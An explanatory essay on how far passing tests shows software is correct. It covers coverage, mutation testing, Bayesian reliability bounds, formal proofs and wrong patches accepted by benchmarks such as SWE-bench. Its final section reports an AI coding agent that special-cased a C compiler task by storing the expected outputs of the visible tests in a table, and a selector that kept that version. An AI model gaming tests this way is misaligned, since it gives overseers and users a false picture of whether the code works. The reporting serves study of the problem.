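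Mutation tools make only small changes, and testers assume that tests which catch small faults will also catch larger ones, an assumption researchers call the *coupling hypothesis*. It is plausible, because a large mistake tends to disturb more of a program's behaviour than a small one, but the leap-year function is an exception. Its fault affects only three years in every 400, and no small change to `y % 4 == 0` would lead a tester to check them. The correct function also passes both tests, so it would count as a surviving mutant, but a tool that swaps operators and numbers would not produce it because that requires adding the missing rule.

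Coverage and mutation score are both calculated from the existing code, so they can both miss code that should have been written but wasn't. A tester can look for missing code by working from the specification instead. Bernot notes that such tests can check whether the program handles every case the specification mentions, and they stay the same when the program changes. One test for each clause of the calendar rule would have included a year like 1900. Most software, though, doesn't have a specification detailed enough for this.

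### Whether higher scores mean more faults found

In *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness* (2014), Laura Inozemtseva and Reid Holmes assembled 31,000 test suites from the existing tests of five large Java programs, the biggest with 724,000 lines. They compared each suite's coverage with the share of deliberately introduced faults (mutants) it detected. Among suites with the same number of tests, the correlation was only low to moderate, and stricter kinds of coverage predicted fault detection no better than statement coverage did. They concluded that coverage helps people find untested code but is a poor target.

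They measured effectiveness by how many mutants a suite killed, so the result matters only if mutants resemble real faults. René Just and colleagues examined this in *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?* (2014), using 357 faults that developers had found and fixed in five open-source programs. Suites that killed more mutants were more likely to detect the real fault, even when coverage was the same. For 73 percent of the faults, the tests that exposed the fault also killed additional mutants of the common kinds. For another 10 percent, this would have required better mutation rules, and the remaining 17 percent had no connection to mutants.

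Researchers have since argued about how to account for the number of tests. Larger suites usually cover more code, kill more mutants and find more faults, so all three can rise together even if coverage and mutation score have little effect on fault detection. Mike Papadakis and colleagues reported in 2018 that the correlation between mutation score and real fault detection became weak once they held suite size constant, although suites with very high scores did find significantly more faults. Yiqun Chen and co-authors objected in 2020 that holding size constant is a mistake. People raise coverage by adding tests, so an experiment that forbids this removes part of the effect it is supposed to measure. The objection is a good one for a team deciding whether to write more tests, but it matters less to someone who wants to know what 90 percent coverage indicates about a finished suite. *Does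 mutation testing improve testing practices?* (Petrović, Ivanković and colleagues, 2021) still called the relation between coverage and test quality a matter of debate.

All of this work concerned code written by people. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (Hamidi, Konstantinou and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison on code from five AI models. The models wrote 233,300 short programs for tasks from four benchmarks, partly from instructions that the researchers had deliberately made vague or incomplete. The researchers compared the programs with reference solutions and found that 73,785 were faulty. They discarded the 43,272 that were easy to expose and kept only the fault that was hardest to expose for each task and model, which left 6,066. They then built test suites by drawing tests at random from a large AI-written pool, keeping only those that raised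 the chosen measure, until each suite scored as high as the whole pool.

| Measure the suites maximised | Share of hard faults triggered |
|---|---|
| Statement coverage | 32.9% |
| Branch coverage | 38.9% |
| Mutation score | 32.2% |

Triggering a fault means that at least one test made the faulty program behave differently from the reference solution. The tests reported only 1 to 2 percent of the faults, mostly because the models had written wrong expected answers, a problem that belongs under the topic of tests written by the code's own author. The percentages are also low partly because Hamidi and colleagues kept only faults that fewer than a quarter of a separate set of tests could trigger. The comparison between measures is more informative. Mutation testing takes far more computation than coverage but did no better, and none of the three measures did much better than choosing tests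 at random.

The researchers suggest that AI models make different mistakes from people, so ordinary mutants no longer resemble the real faults. Vague instructions may explain part of this mismatch, because they can lead a model to write tidy code for the wrong problem. Mutants of that code are then variations on a solution to the wrong problem.

### Mutation testing at Google and Meta

Google has used mutation testing on a large scale, as a source of suggestions rather than a score to maximise. Its system mutates only the lines a programmer is changing and shows a few surviving mutants during code review. *State of Mutation Testing at Google* describes an early version, used by 6,000 engineers, that skipped lines no test executed, since every mutant there would survive. It also skipped "arid" lines, where a mutant would be of no interest to the programmer. By the time of *Practical Mutation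 Testing at Scale*, more than 24,000 developers on over 1,000 projects used the system. It had also begun to choose kinds of mutant that developers had found useful before.

*An Industrial Application of Mutation Testing*, which analysed 1.9 million sets of changes, concluded that killing every mutant is "neither practical nor desirable". Some surviving mutants behave the same as the original code, and others could be killed only by tests that nobody wants to maintain. The benefit comes from showing programmers individual survivors, which motivates them to write more tests, according to *Please fix this mutant* (Petrović, Ivanković and colleagues, 2023).

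Meta uses AI models to write both the mutants and the tests that catch them. Foster and her co-authors asked a model to put realistic privacy bugs into 10,795 classes, or units of code, from apps such as WhatsApp and Instagram. This produced 9,095 mutants that compiled and passed the existing tests. The system judged that 4,660 of them behaved differently from the original, and it wrote 571 new tests that each caught a mutant the old tests had missed. Of these tests, 277 executed no new lines, so a team looking only at line coverage would have thrown away almost half of them. In trials with WhatsApp and Messenger, engineers accepted 73 percent of the tests they reviewed but thought only 36 percent had to do with privacy.

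These were what *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (2025) calls *hardening tests*, which pass on the current code and protect it against later changes. They cannot reveal a fault that the code already has, because the system discards any test that fails. A *catching test* is meant to fail on a proposed change, revealing a fault before the change is merged.

*Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta* (Becker, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that writes catching tests for high-risk changes. A model reads the change, infers its purpose and lists ways in which it could go wrong. For each possible mistake, the system creates a mutant by adding the mistake to the old version of the code, then writes a test that passes on the old version and fails on the mutant. It then runs the tests on the real change. At least one test failed for 7.9 percent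 of the changes. A simpler version, which treated the change itself as the mutant without inferring its purpose, produced a failing test for 4.0 percent.

A failing test shows only that the change alters the program's behaviour, which may be what the programmer wanted. Automatic filters therefore removed the less convincing failures. The team analysed 22,126 generated tests and, over about six weeks, asked 41 engineers whether the behaviour a test had flagged was intended. Eight engineers confirmed a bug, and four of the eight bugs would have caused serious failures. Those four are good evidence that mutants modelled on plausible mistakes can help find real ones. Nobody knows how many bugs the high-risk changes contained, so the share that the tests caught is unknown.

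### Wrong programs that official tests accepted

Programming contests offer a rare chance to count false passes, because the tasks are short and precisely stated, and experts write the official tests to reject wrong solutions. In *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors*, Xie, Xie and colleagues (2026) examined 20,375 programs that people had submitted for 106 problems on the contest site AtCoder. The official tests had accepted all of these programs. The researchers gave a coding agent, OpenAI's Codex, the text of each problem and one accepted solution, and asked it to write tests that would expose wrong programs. The agent saw neither the official tests nor the programs being checked.

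A new test can itself be wrong, so the researchers checked each finding in several ways. Eight accepted solutions had to agree on the expected output, and a separate program confirmed that each input obeyed the rules of the problem. After unrepeatable results and programs that were merely slow had been removed, 729 accepted programs flagged by Codex's tests remained. The researchers then ran a larger group of 80 accepted programs and withdrew 125 findings, 123 of them from a single problem, because most of the group gave the same output as the flagged program. Another 15 findings were harmless rounding differences.

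That left 589 wrong programs, or 2.9 percent of those examined. They were spread over 74 of the 106 problems, and few were copies of one another. Four other agents went through the same process, and the five together found 906 wrong programs, or 4.4 percent. These figures are minimums because they exclude faults that no agent tested for. Both figures also cover only the earliest accepted programs for each problem, about 9 percent of the total, so they are not rates for the whole site.

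The researchers also ran the official tests and the agents' tests on 26,682 programs that AtCoder had rejected. Under scoring that ignored programs that failed only by running too long, the official tests caught 93.6 percent and the agents' tests caught between 91.9 and 93.2 percent. Codex's tests missed 1,136 wrong programs that the official tests caught. Good test suites written separately evidently have different gaps, so running both finds faults that either alone would miss.

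Passing is weaker evidence of correctness when the tests are only examples. Xie and colleagues also collected 596 AI-written solutions that passed the public sample tests for 41 recent problems on Codeforces, another contest site. At least 63 of the solutions were wrong.

### Security faults behind working features

Functional tests check that a program does what its users want in normal use. Attackers choose inputs that wouldn't come up in normal use, so a program can pass these tests and still be easy to attack. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (Bai, Waseem and colleagues, 2026) studied this in code from seven AI agent systems, all running GPT-4o-mini. The agents received 150 tasks that involved writing secure code or repairing a known vulnerability, and produced 1,030 usable results.

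The researchers first checked that each result was valid code and passed the available functional checks. They then searched the passing results for vulnerabilities, using an automated scanner and a formula that scored signs of danger, such as user input reaching a command the computer will execute. These methods flagged 252 results, and manual review confirmed 170 of them.

| What went wrong | Cases | Share |
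|---|---|---|
| The agent left out a necessary protection | 82 | 48.2% |
| The agent added a new vulnerability | 52 | 30.6% |
| The agent added a protection that was too weak | 36 | 21.2% |

In one case, a program built a system command from text supplied by a user, so an attacker could add other commands. The agent renamed some variables and limited the length of the text, but still passed it to the system. The tests used only harmless text, for which the program gave the expected output. In another case, the agent tried to keep users inside one folder by comparing file paths as plain text. Such a check can be fooled, for example because the path of a folder called "files-private" begins with the path of one called "files".

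The 170 cases do not show how common such faults are. Bai and colleagues chose many of the tasks to find more examples of particular failures, and they used one small model that was already old in 2026. Both choices could make the share higher than in ordinary work. But they did not manually review results that the scanner and the formula had passed, so they may have missed some vulnerabilities.

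The largest group is omissions, like the missing century rule. Full coverage would not have revealed the vulnerability in the program that built a system command, because the dangerous line ran in every test and worked. One test with a hostile input could have exposed it, but somebody would have had to think of the attack first.

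## How likely failure remains after the tests pass

Even good test suites accept some wrong programs, as the contest data showed, so passing makes correctness more likely but doesn't establish it. The probability that passing code is correct depends on how often the tests accept wrong code and how likely the code was to be correct beforehand.

### From a pass to a probability

Let p be the probability that the code is correct before testing, s the probability that correct code passes, and q the *false-pass rate*, the probability that incorrect code passes. Of all the code a team might test, a share ps is correct and passes, and a share (1 − p)q is incorrect and passes. The probability that passing code is correct is the first share divided by the sum of the two:

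ps / (ps + (1 − p)q)

This is Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in light of new evidence. Suppose correct changes always pass (s = 1) and one wrong change in five also passes (q = 0.2). If an author is right half the time, then out of 100 changes, all 50 correct ones pass and so do 10 of the 50 wrong ones. Of the 60 that pass, 83 percent are correct. If the author is right only a tenth of the time, 10 correct changes and 18 of the 90 wrong ones pass the same tests, so only 36 percent of the passing changes are correct.

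| p, correct before testing | q, wrong code that passes | Correct, given a pass |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 83% |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 36% |
| 0.1 | 0.02 | 85% |

The last row shows that better tests can make up for a worse author. If only one in fifty wrong programs passes, the second author's passing code is correct 85 percent of the time.

A pass multiplies the odds that the code is correct by s/q, where s is the probability that correct code passes and q is the probability that wrong code passes. If the two are equal, a pass leaves the odds unchanged. Overly strict tests and flaky tests lower s because they can fail correct code. Even for the same test suite, q rises when an author keeps adjusting the code until the tests pass.

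Teams seldom know p or q, but the contest data allow a direct estimate of how many passing programs are correct. By Xie and colleagues' counts, at most 89 percent of the AI-written solutions that passed the sample tests were correct, compared with at most about 96 percent of the human-written programs that AtCoder's official tests accepted.

### How many random tests a fault can survive

The formula puts all wrong code in one class, but a fault that affects half of all inputs is much easier to find than one that affects one input in a billion. Reliability engineers therefore estimate how often the code fails. They use the term *demand* for each occasion when the code has to respond. Let f be the probability that the code fails on a demand chosen at random from those it will receive in use.

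If a tester chooses n demands independently in the same way, the code passes them all with probability (1 − f)^n. This falls to 5 percent when n × ln(1 − f) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small f, ln(1 − f) is close to −f, so n is about 3/f. If n random tests all pass, the tester can therefore claim with 95 percent confidence that f is below about 3/n. For 99 percent confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6. According to *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015), an assessor of safety equipment needs 30,000 demands without a failure to show with 95 percent confidence that a function fails on fewer than one demand in 10,000, and 46,000 to show it with 99 percent confidence.

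In this calculation, 95 percent confidence means that software with a failure rate above the bound would have at most a 5 percent chance of passing every test (Salako and Zhao, 2022, *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*). This is different from a 95 percent probability that f is below the bound. Calculating that probability requires a *prior*, a statement of how likely each value of f was before testing. If every value from 0 to 1 was equally likely, the probability is also about 95 percent.

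The leap-year function `y % 4 == 0` is wrong for 3 years in every 400, so f is 0.0075 if every year in the cycle is equally likely. Two random tests would both pass 98.5 percent of the time. It takes about 398 random tests to have a 95 percent chance of exposing the fault. A single test for 1900 would expose it more efficiently, but random testing gives an estimate of how likely failure is without requiring a guess about where the fault is.

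However many tests pass, the number is never zero. After a million passes, f could still be almost three in a million.

### What the bound assumes

The tests must follow the *operating profile*, which records how often each kind of input occurs in use. The leap-year function never fails in a booking system that uses it only for dates from 1901 to 2099, but it fails on three out of four entries when a historian uses it on a list of century years. *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* (Littlewood, 2000) therefore treats reliability as a property of a program in a particular environment.

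Ladkin and his co-author insist that the test inputs and the future inputs must have identical distributions. They give the example of software that stops doing its critical job when a particular combination of inputs switches it into maintenance mode. The supplier's records naturally leave out maintenance sessions, so they can show years of faultless operation. If that combination occasionally occurs in a customer's system, the software will fail there, even though the inputs otherwise match the records exactly.

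Programmers choose the tests in an ordinary suite to cover particular features and suspected weaknesses, not to follow an operating profile. So 3,000 passing unit tests do not show that the program fails on fewer than one demand in 1,000. They may be better or worse evidence than 3,000 random demands, but the formula cannot determine which.

The bound also holds only if the oracle detects every failure. If the oracle detects only half of them, the probability of passing n tests becomes (1 − f/2)^n, and the bound doubles to about 6/n. If it detects none, passing the tests puts no limit on f. For example, a tester who believes that every fourth year is a leap year could test code with the same error on millions of random years without recording a failure.

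A third assumption is that the code does not change. Repairing a fault that a test reveals may introduce a new one, and the earlier test record gives no upper bound on how serious the new fault could be. In Littlewood's view, the cautious course is to treat the repaired program as new and restart the count. A project that changes its code every day would therefore never accumulate much of a record.

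*Reliability growth models* are statistical models that extrapolate from the improvement earlier repairs brought, so that evidence from before a repair can still be used. Further testing brings diminishing returns, because faults that show up often tend to be found and removed first. In one command and control system that Littlewood describes, the estimated average time to the next failure was 289 seconds after 6,380 seconds of testing. After 74,364 seconds, nearly twelve times as much testing, it was 1,054 seconds, less than four times as long. Rare faults may explain the slowdown. In data from large IBM systems, about a third of the faults would each show up only about once in 5,000 years of operation.

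Finally, the tests must be independent, and the probability of failure must stay the same from one to the next. Running the test for 2024 a thousand times adds no evidence beyond the first run. Dependence is less obvious in programs that store data, where something left behind by one test can change the result of a later one. Tests can also share a condition that nobody has noticed. Ladkin and Littlewood describe a developer who assured assessors that a program did not depend on GPS signals. The assessors switched on a GPS jammer, and the program soon stopped working properly. If GPS signals had been available during all the earlier tests, those tests would have missed the problem, however many there were.

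### A failure rate of one in a billion

Even if every assumption holds, testing can support only modest claims. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, worked through a requirement typical of flight control, a failure probability of one in a billion for a 10-hour mission. Software that just meets it fails on average once in 10 billion hours. Running several copies at once shortens the wait for a failure, but not by enough:

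| Copies under test | Expected time to the first failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,141,550 years |
| 10 | 114,155 years |
| 100 | 11,415 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

A single failure is also too little data for a confident estimate. By the 3/n rule, 95 percent confidence would require 30 billion hours without a failure, about three times the figures in the table.

Running the tests faster than real time helps only if the system receives inputs rarely. If a test takes a tenth of a second and the real system receives one input a day, the expected testing time falls to 1.32 years. A flight control system receives at least ten inputs a second, so tests of that length save no time. The tester also has to judge every output, which often takes longer than producing it.

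Butler and Finelli considered two ways around the problem and rejected both. They applied a growth model to an experimental program whose failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would meet the requirement after 23 repairs, but finding the last of those faults would take about 340,000 years. They also considered running three separately written versions and accepting the majority answer. If each version fails once in a million executions and the failures are independent, two versions will fail together only about three times in a trillion. But confirming that joint failures are that rare would again take an impossible amount of testing.

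Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini published a parallel argument in the same year. Littlewood summarises its result as follows: after a system has run for some time without failing, an observer with no other evidence can claim only a 50:50 chance that it will run for the same time again. If every value of f was equally likely at the start, the probability that the next m demands all succeed after n successes is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). After 1,000 passing tests, the next 1,000 demands have about a 50 percent chance of all succeeding, and the next ten have about a 99 percent chance.

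Both arguments concern what an assessor can demonstrate before a system enters service. Some software has turned out to be extremely reliable, as Littlewood points out, but testing alone could not have shown this in advance.

### Adding evidence from before the tests

The 50:50 result assumes an observer who knows nothing beforehand. Engineers usually know something, such as how earlier versions performed or what an analysis of the code found, and Bayesian methods can combine this knowledge with the test results. But these methods need a prior, which states how likely each possible failure rate was before testing, and few people can specify one exactly. With *conservative Bayesian inference*, engineers state only a few beliefs they can defend, and the method finds the most pessimistic result that any prior consistent with those beliefs would give.

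A belief that the software may have no faults is especially useful. Suppose an assessor is 90 percent sure that f is zero and has no opinion about the remaining 10 percent. After the software passes n tests, the probability that the next n demands all succeed is at least 97 percent, whatever the assessor assumes about that 10 percent. For the observer who knew nothing, it was 50 percent. If the assessor is initially only 50 percent sure that f is zero, the minimum is 83 percent.

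The worst case is a fault with about an even chance of escaping n tests, because testing would probably have exposed a fault that caused failures more often, and one that caused them less often would probably stay hidden during the next n demands too. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, derive worst-case probabilities of this kind for safety-critical software.

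The result is only as reliable as the initial 90 percent, and Littlewood doubts that a good development process can justify such a figure. Little data exists on how reliable the software from particular processes turns out to be, and even good data would give only an average over many projects. At the Sizewell B nuclear power station in England, assessors judged about 100,000 lines of reactor protection software using evidence from the development process, extensive testing and automated code analysis. They agreed that the evidence supported a rate of one failure in 1,000 demands but not the original target of one in 10,000. A new review of the plant's safety showed that one in 1,000 was enough.

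A simple backup can support a stronger claim of reliability. Littlewood supposes that a complex main system fails on one demand in 10,000 and that a much simpler backup has a 99 percent probability of being perfect. Even if an imperfect backup fails whenever the main system does, the probability that both fail on a given demand is 0.0001 × 0.01, or one in a million. This assumes that the main system is no more likely to fail when the backup is imperfect. That is more plausible than assuming that two imperfect programs fail independently, but nobody can test it directly.

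The calculation can also allow for doubt about whether test results are independent of one another. Salako and Zhao examined three assessors with different priors who wanted to show that a protection system fails on fewer than one demand in 10,000. Each assessor allowed a 5 percent chance that one success makes the next more likely, and a 5 percent chance that it makes the next less likely. As failure-free tests accumulated, the assessors' worst-case confidence in the system rose to a peak and then fell towards zero.

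The fall occurs because flawed testing can also produce a perfect record. A program that fails on one demand in 5,000 is very unlikely to pass a million independent tests, but it will almost certainly pass them if the tests are all too easy or the oracle cannot recognise a failure. After a long enough perfect record, the evidence for flawed testing outweighs a prior belief that it was improbable. The calculation always uses the most pessimistic prior that the assessor's beliefs allow, so it does not show that more passing tests are bad news in general. Even so, an assessor who sees a perfect record should spend some effort checking the tests, for instance by confirming that they fail on code with a known fault.

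### Exhaustive checking and proof

These calculations are necessary only when the tests are a sample of the possible inputs, and exhaustive testing is sometimes practical. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) describes a test system for a control algorithm already in service, which ran 320 tests a second on each processor core. At that speed, 32 cores could try every combination of three 8-bit integers and three yes-or-no flags, about 134 million cases, within a day. The oracle, an executable formal specification, took most of the time. Without it, each core could have run about a million cases a second.

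Ashmore also suggests testing exhaustively where it matters most. If a monitor must shut a machine down under certain conditions, and only a few million inputs meet them, a tester can try all of those inputs. Passing every test would show that the monitor never misses a necessary shutdown, but not that it never triggers an unnecessary one.

A *formal proof* covers every input by reasoning about the code instead of running it. Programmers write the specification in a mathematical language, and a program called a verifier checks each step of the proof that the code satisfies it. If the verifier is sound and accepts the proof, the false-pass rate relative to that specification is zero. However, the proof depends on assumptions about everything it doesn't cover. Engineers call the unproven parts it relies on the *trusted computing base*, which includes the specification, the verifier, the operating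 system and the hardware.

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, looked for bugs in three systems that came with machine-checked proofs. All three keep copies of data on several computers and have to keep them consistent when messages go missing or machines crash. The researchers read the code, tested it under simulated network and disk problems, and found 16 bugs:

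| Where the bug was | Number |
|---|---|
| Unproven code connecting the system to the network, disk and other resources | 11 |
| Specification | 2 |
| Verification tools | 3 |

Most of the 11 bugs in the connecting code made servers crash or hang. One server, for example, crashed when the operating system didn't deliver a client's whole request at once. Two of the bugs in the tools could make the verification accept incorrect programs.

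One specification bug concerned repeated requests. A network can deliver the same request twice, and a server that carries it out twice may give wrong results. The IronFleet system contained code to prevent this, but its specification did not require it. The researchers disabled the protection by changing seven lines, and the program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers replied that they had known about the omission and that the protection was not part of what they had set out to prove. No verifier could have settled this disagreement, because it is about what the specification should contain.

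In more than eight months, Fonseca and colleagues found no bugs in the proven protocols, the rules by which the computers coordinate, though they found many such bugs in the records of mature systems without proofs. Three research prototypes are a small sample, but the result suggests that the proofs worked where they applied and that the remaining bugs were at the edges of what the proofs covered. The researchers recommend testing there. They built tools that detect 13 of the 16 bugs they found, and one that disables parts of a program to see whether the proof then fails, much as mutation testing does for a test suite.

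### Proofs written by AI

Formal proof has been rare in ordinary software because it takes so much expert work, and AI models may change that. Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, assembled 12,504 formal specifications in three verification languages and asked models to write both the code and the proof. The models received the verifier's error messages and had a fixed number of attempts to correct their work. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) lists the results for the best single model in each language, and for all the models together, where a task counts as solved if any model solved it:

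| Language | Best single model | Solved | Solved by any model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dafny | Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.5% | 82.2% |
| Verus, for the language Rust | GPT-5 | 30.9% | 44.3% |
| Lean | GPT-5 | 17.9% | 26.8% |

These models date from 2025, and newer ones probably do better. Bursuc and colleagues report that the success rate for verifying given programs in Dafny, without having to write them, rose from 68 to 96 percent in a year. Progress in code verification is harder to follow than in mathematics, where leading systems prove more than 90 percent of the statements in a widely used set of olympiad problems. According to *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026), code verification has far fewer benchmarks, and researchers working in Lean and Verus have not settled on a standard one.

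A model can retry any number of times against a sound verifier without producing a false proof, whereas repeated attempts against a set of tests make a false pass more likely. The benchmark supplies the specifications, but in an ordinary project somebody has to write them. If the specification of the leap-year function required only that any year for which it returns true is divisible by 4, the verifier would accept a function that always returns false.

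## When code is written or selected to pass the tests

Programmers and coding agents run the tests while they work and keep changing the code until everything passes. The tests then help determine which code gets submitted, so a pass can be weaker evidence that the code is correct than if the same tests were run only after the code was finished. The calculations so far don't account for this, because they assume that the code is finished before it is tested.

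A change is plausible if it passes the given tests and correct if it meets the specification. If an author uses the tests to produce a change, and the change passes them but is wrong on other inputs, researchers say it *overfits* the test suite. The term comes from statistics, where a model overfits if it matches the data used to build it but predicts new data badly.

### Drawing, revising and special-casing

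Suppose an agent writes one candidate after another for the same task, learns nothing from the failures, and submits the first candidate that passes. By Bayes' theorem, the submitted code is as likely to be correct as if it had passed on the first try, however many candidates failed before it. If 10 percent of the agent's candidates are correct, and the tests accept all correct code and 20 percent of wrong code, that probability is 36 percent.

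The amount of accepted code does change. For 100 tasks, the expected results are:

| Candidates allowed per task | Correct code accepted | Wrong code accepted | Nothing accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 18 | 72 |
| 5 | 29 | 52 | 19 |
| 10 | 34 | 62 | 4 |
| No limit | 36 | 64 | 0 |

The agent completes more tasks, but the team also accepts more than three times as much wrong code.

The proportion of accepted programs that are correct stays constant only if all the tasks are equally hard. Suppose instead that the agent's attempts are correct half the time on 50 of the 100 tasks and never on the other 50. With one candidate per task, the tests accept 25 correct programs and 15 wrong ones, so 63 percent of the accepted programs are correct. With no limit on candidates, the agent eventually submits a program for every task, but only 42 percent are correct, because most of the extra submissions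 are for tasks it cannot solve.

Older repair tools had a similar problem. *Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes Fan Long and Martin Rinard's study of two such tools, in which plausible but wrong candidates outnumbered correct ones by orders of magnitude. When the tools stopped at an early plausible candidate, allowing more kinds of change reduced the number of correct repairs they found.

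When an author reads the test failures before trying again, the attempts are no longer independent. Suppose the leap-year suite includes a test for 1900, which `y % 4 == 0` fails. An author who understands the failure will add the century rule, but one who only wants the test to pass can write `y % 4 == 0 and y != 1900`, which is still wrong for 2100. The 1900 test can't detect this error because it checks only the year that the author hard-coded.

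Revision can make more of the finished code correct while also raising the false-pass rate. If an author always keeps revising until every test passes, the finished code will pass whether or not it is correct. A team then learns nothing from the pass beyond what it already knew about how often this author ends up with correct code.

*Special-casing* is an extreme version of the exception for 1900. The author writes code that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected answers, as `y == 2024` does for the original two tests. This can pass any suite whose inputs and answers the author can read, even if the author doesn't understand the task.

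### The first repair tools

Researchers encountered the problem early in work on *automated program repair*, which aims to fix bugs without a programmer. GenProg, one of the first such tools, creates variants of a faulty program and searches for one that passes every test, including those the original failed.

In 2012, the developers of GenProg, a patch-generation tool, claimed to have fixed 55 of 105 bugs at a cost of $8 each. Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) re-examined the patches reported for GenProg and two similar tools, RSRepair and AE, in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*. They found that most of the patches gave wrong outputs on the tests they had supposedly passed.

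The cause was the *test harness*, the software that runs the tests and records the results. According to Wu and colleagues, some harnesses checked only for a weak sign that the output was right. Several of the bugs were in the interpreter for the PHP programming language, and for those bugs the harness used the patched interpreter to help judge whether that same interpreter passed its tests.

Most of the patches that really passed were wrong too. Qi and colleagues found that the overwhelming majority of accepted patches were equivalent to a single change that deleted functionality. Deleting a feature can make a failing test pass if the failure occurred in that feature and no other test needs it. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, cite a later check of another collection of bugs, in which researchers examined 84 plausible patches by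 hand and found only 11 correct.

In *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?*, also published in 2015, Smith, Barr and colleagues criticised the usual practice of evaluating repair tools with the same tests used to produce the patches, because it cannot separate correct patches from overfitted ones. They judged the patches with a separate set of tests. When a program already passed most of its tests, the tools were as likely to break tests as to fix them.

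Smith and colleagues found that novice programmers overfitted too, and that the tools did no worse than the novices. A person who treats passing the tests as the goal can therefore make the same mistake, so overfitting does not depend on a machine searching blindly through variants.

### Wrong patches that SWE-bench accepted

In SWE-bench, an agent sees the text of an issue but not the tests used to evaluate its patch. A wrong patch that passes has therefore not overfitted those tests in the usual sense. Such patches indicate how much wrong code passes even when the author cannot fit it to the tests.

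In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) looked for these patches on the public leaderboards of SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 problems that partly overlaps with Verified. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o to write additional tests, then ran them on the official fixes and on agents' patches that the benchmark had accepted. When an official fix and an agent's patch gave different results, two of the researchers examined the code and decided whether the original tests were too weak.

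One of the 36 problems identified as under-tested required seaborn, a library for drawing charts, to handle missing data when fitting a curve. The official test covers only the case where both the x and the y values have gaps. An agent from IBM submitted a patch that passed this test but raised an error when only the x values had gaps.

The harness was at fault here too. SWE-bench determines which tests passed by reading a log, and its script misread entries that spanned multiple lines. In one Django problem, the script recorded the comment "Regression for #9362" as the name of a test. Yu and his co-authors repaired the script, which corrected the list of tests for more than half the problems in each set.

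| | SWE-bench Lite | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Under-tested problems | 23 of 300 | 26 of 500 |
| Accepted patches for those problems | 599 | 584 |
| Of these, wrong according to the new tests | 170 (28.4%) | 92 (15.7%) |
| Wrong according to the repaired script | 64 | 79 |
| Wrong according to the tests and script together | 176 | 169 |

The last row totals 345 patches that the benchmark had wrongly accepted. The percentages apply only to problems with known gaps in their tests, so they are much higher than the rate for all accepted patches. On SWE-bench Verified, the leading agent lost 7 of its 275 accepted patches and the runner-up lost 3 of 271, which left them tied for first place. These figures are minimums, because GPT-4o's tests also have gaps.

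Wang and his co-authors started from all 877 accepted patches from three agents on SWE-bench Verified. The benchmark normally runs only the test files that the original pull request changed. When they ran every test file in each project, 68 patches (7.8 percent) broke something that the official fix did not.

The researchers then developed PatchDiff, a tool that asks a small AI model to write tests on which an agent's patch and the official fix behave differently. It found such tests for 260 patches, or 29.6 percent. Different behaviour is not necessarily wrong, so the researchers examined 77 of these patches by hand:

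| Judgment | Patches |
|---|---|
| Certainly wrong | 22 |
| Correct | 4 |
| Impossible to decide from the available information | 51 |

One wrong patch was for the mathematics library SymPy. With automatic evaluation turned off, the library could not create an ordinary point because its check for imaginary coordinates wrongly identified the coordinates as imaginary. The official fix corrects that check. The agent's patch skips it whenever evaluation is off, so SymPy then accepts imaginary coordinates as well as ordinary ones.

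One undecidable patch was for Matplotlib, a plotting library that could not save certain figures to a file. The agent's patch removes the figure's connection to its drawing surface so that the figure can be saved, but the connection is still missing after the figure is loaded. The official fix makes it available again. The issue did not specify what should happen after loading.

Wang and colleagues estimate, from the cases that could be judged with certainty, that about 11 percent of all accepted patches are wrong. If every undecidable patch were also wrong, the figure would be about 31 percent. More testing cannot narrow this range, because the issues do not specify the behaviour in dispute. Both studies covered agents that are old by 2026 standards, so the rates for newer agents may differ.

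### Agents that could see the tests

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that could work directly against a test suite. Each of its 30 tasks is to build a complete system. In the researchers' own versions, the smallest system, a program that reads the JSON data format, takes about 1,500 lines, and the largest, the core of an operating system, takes about 110,000.

For every task, the agent receives a written specification and a set of *visible tests*, each checking one feature, which it can run after each revision. The researchers then run held-out tests that the agent never sees, which combine the same features. In the database task, for example, separate visible tests check whether the program can join two tables and whether it can group rows. A held-out test checks whether it can do both in a single request.

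The most extreme result came from a task to write a C compiler. OpenAI's coding agent Codex ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler, GCC, and stored their outputs in a 2,900-line table. The compiler it wrote looked up each program in the table and produced code that printed the stored output. It passed 97 percent of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones.

Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a genuine compiler that passed 53 percent of the visible tests and 43 percent of the held-out ones. A search program called AIDE selected which version to keep, and it replaced this better program with the special-cased table because the table scored higher on the visible tests.

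Deliberate exploits of this kind were rare. More often, an agent built features that worked separately but not together. One database passed all the visible tests but only 35 percent of the held-out ones. It handled each type of request with separate code, so the part that grouped rows could not find columns from a joined table.

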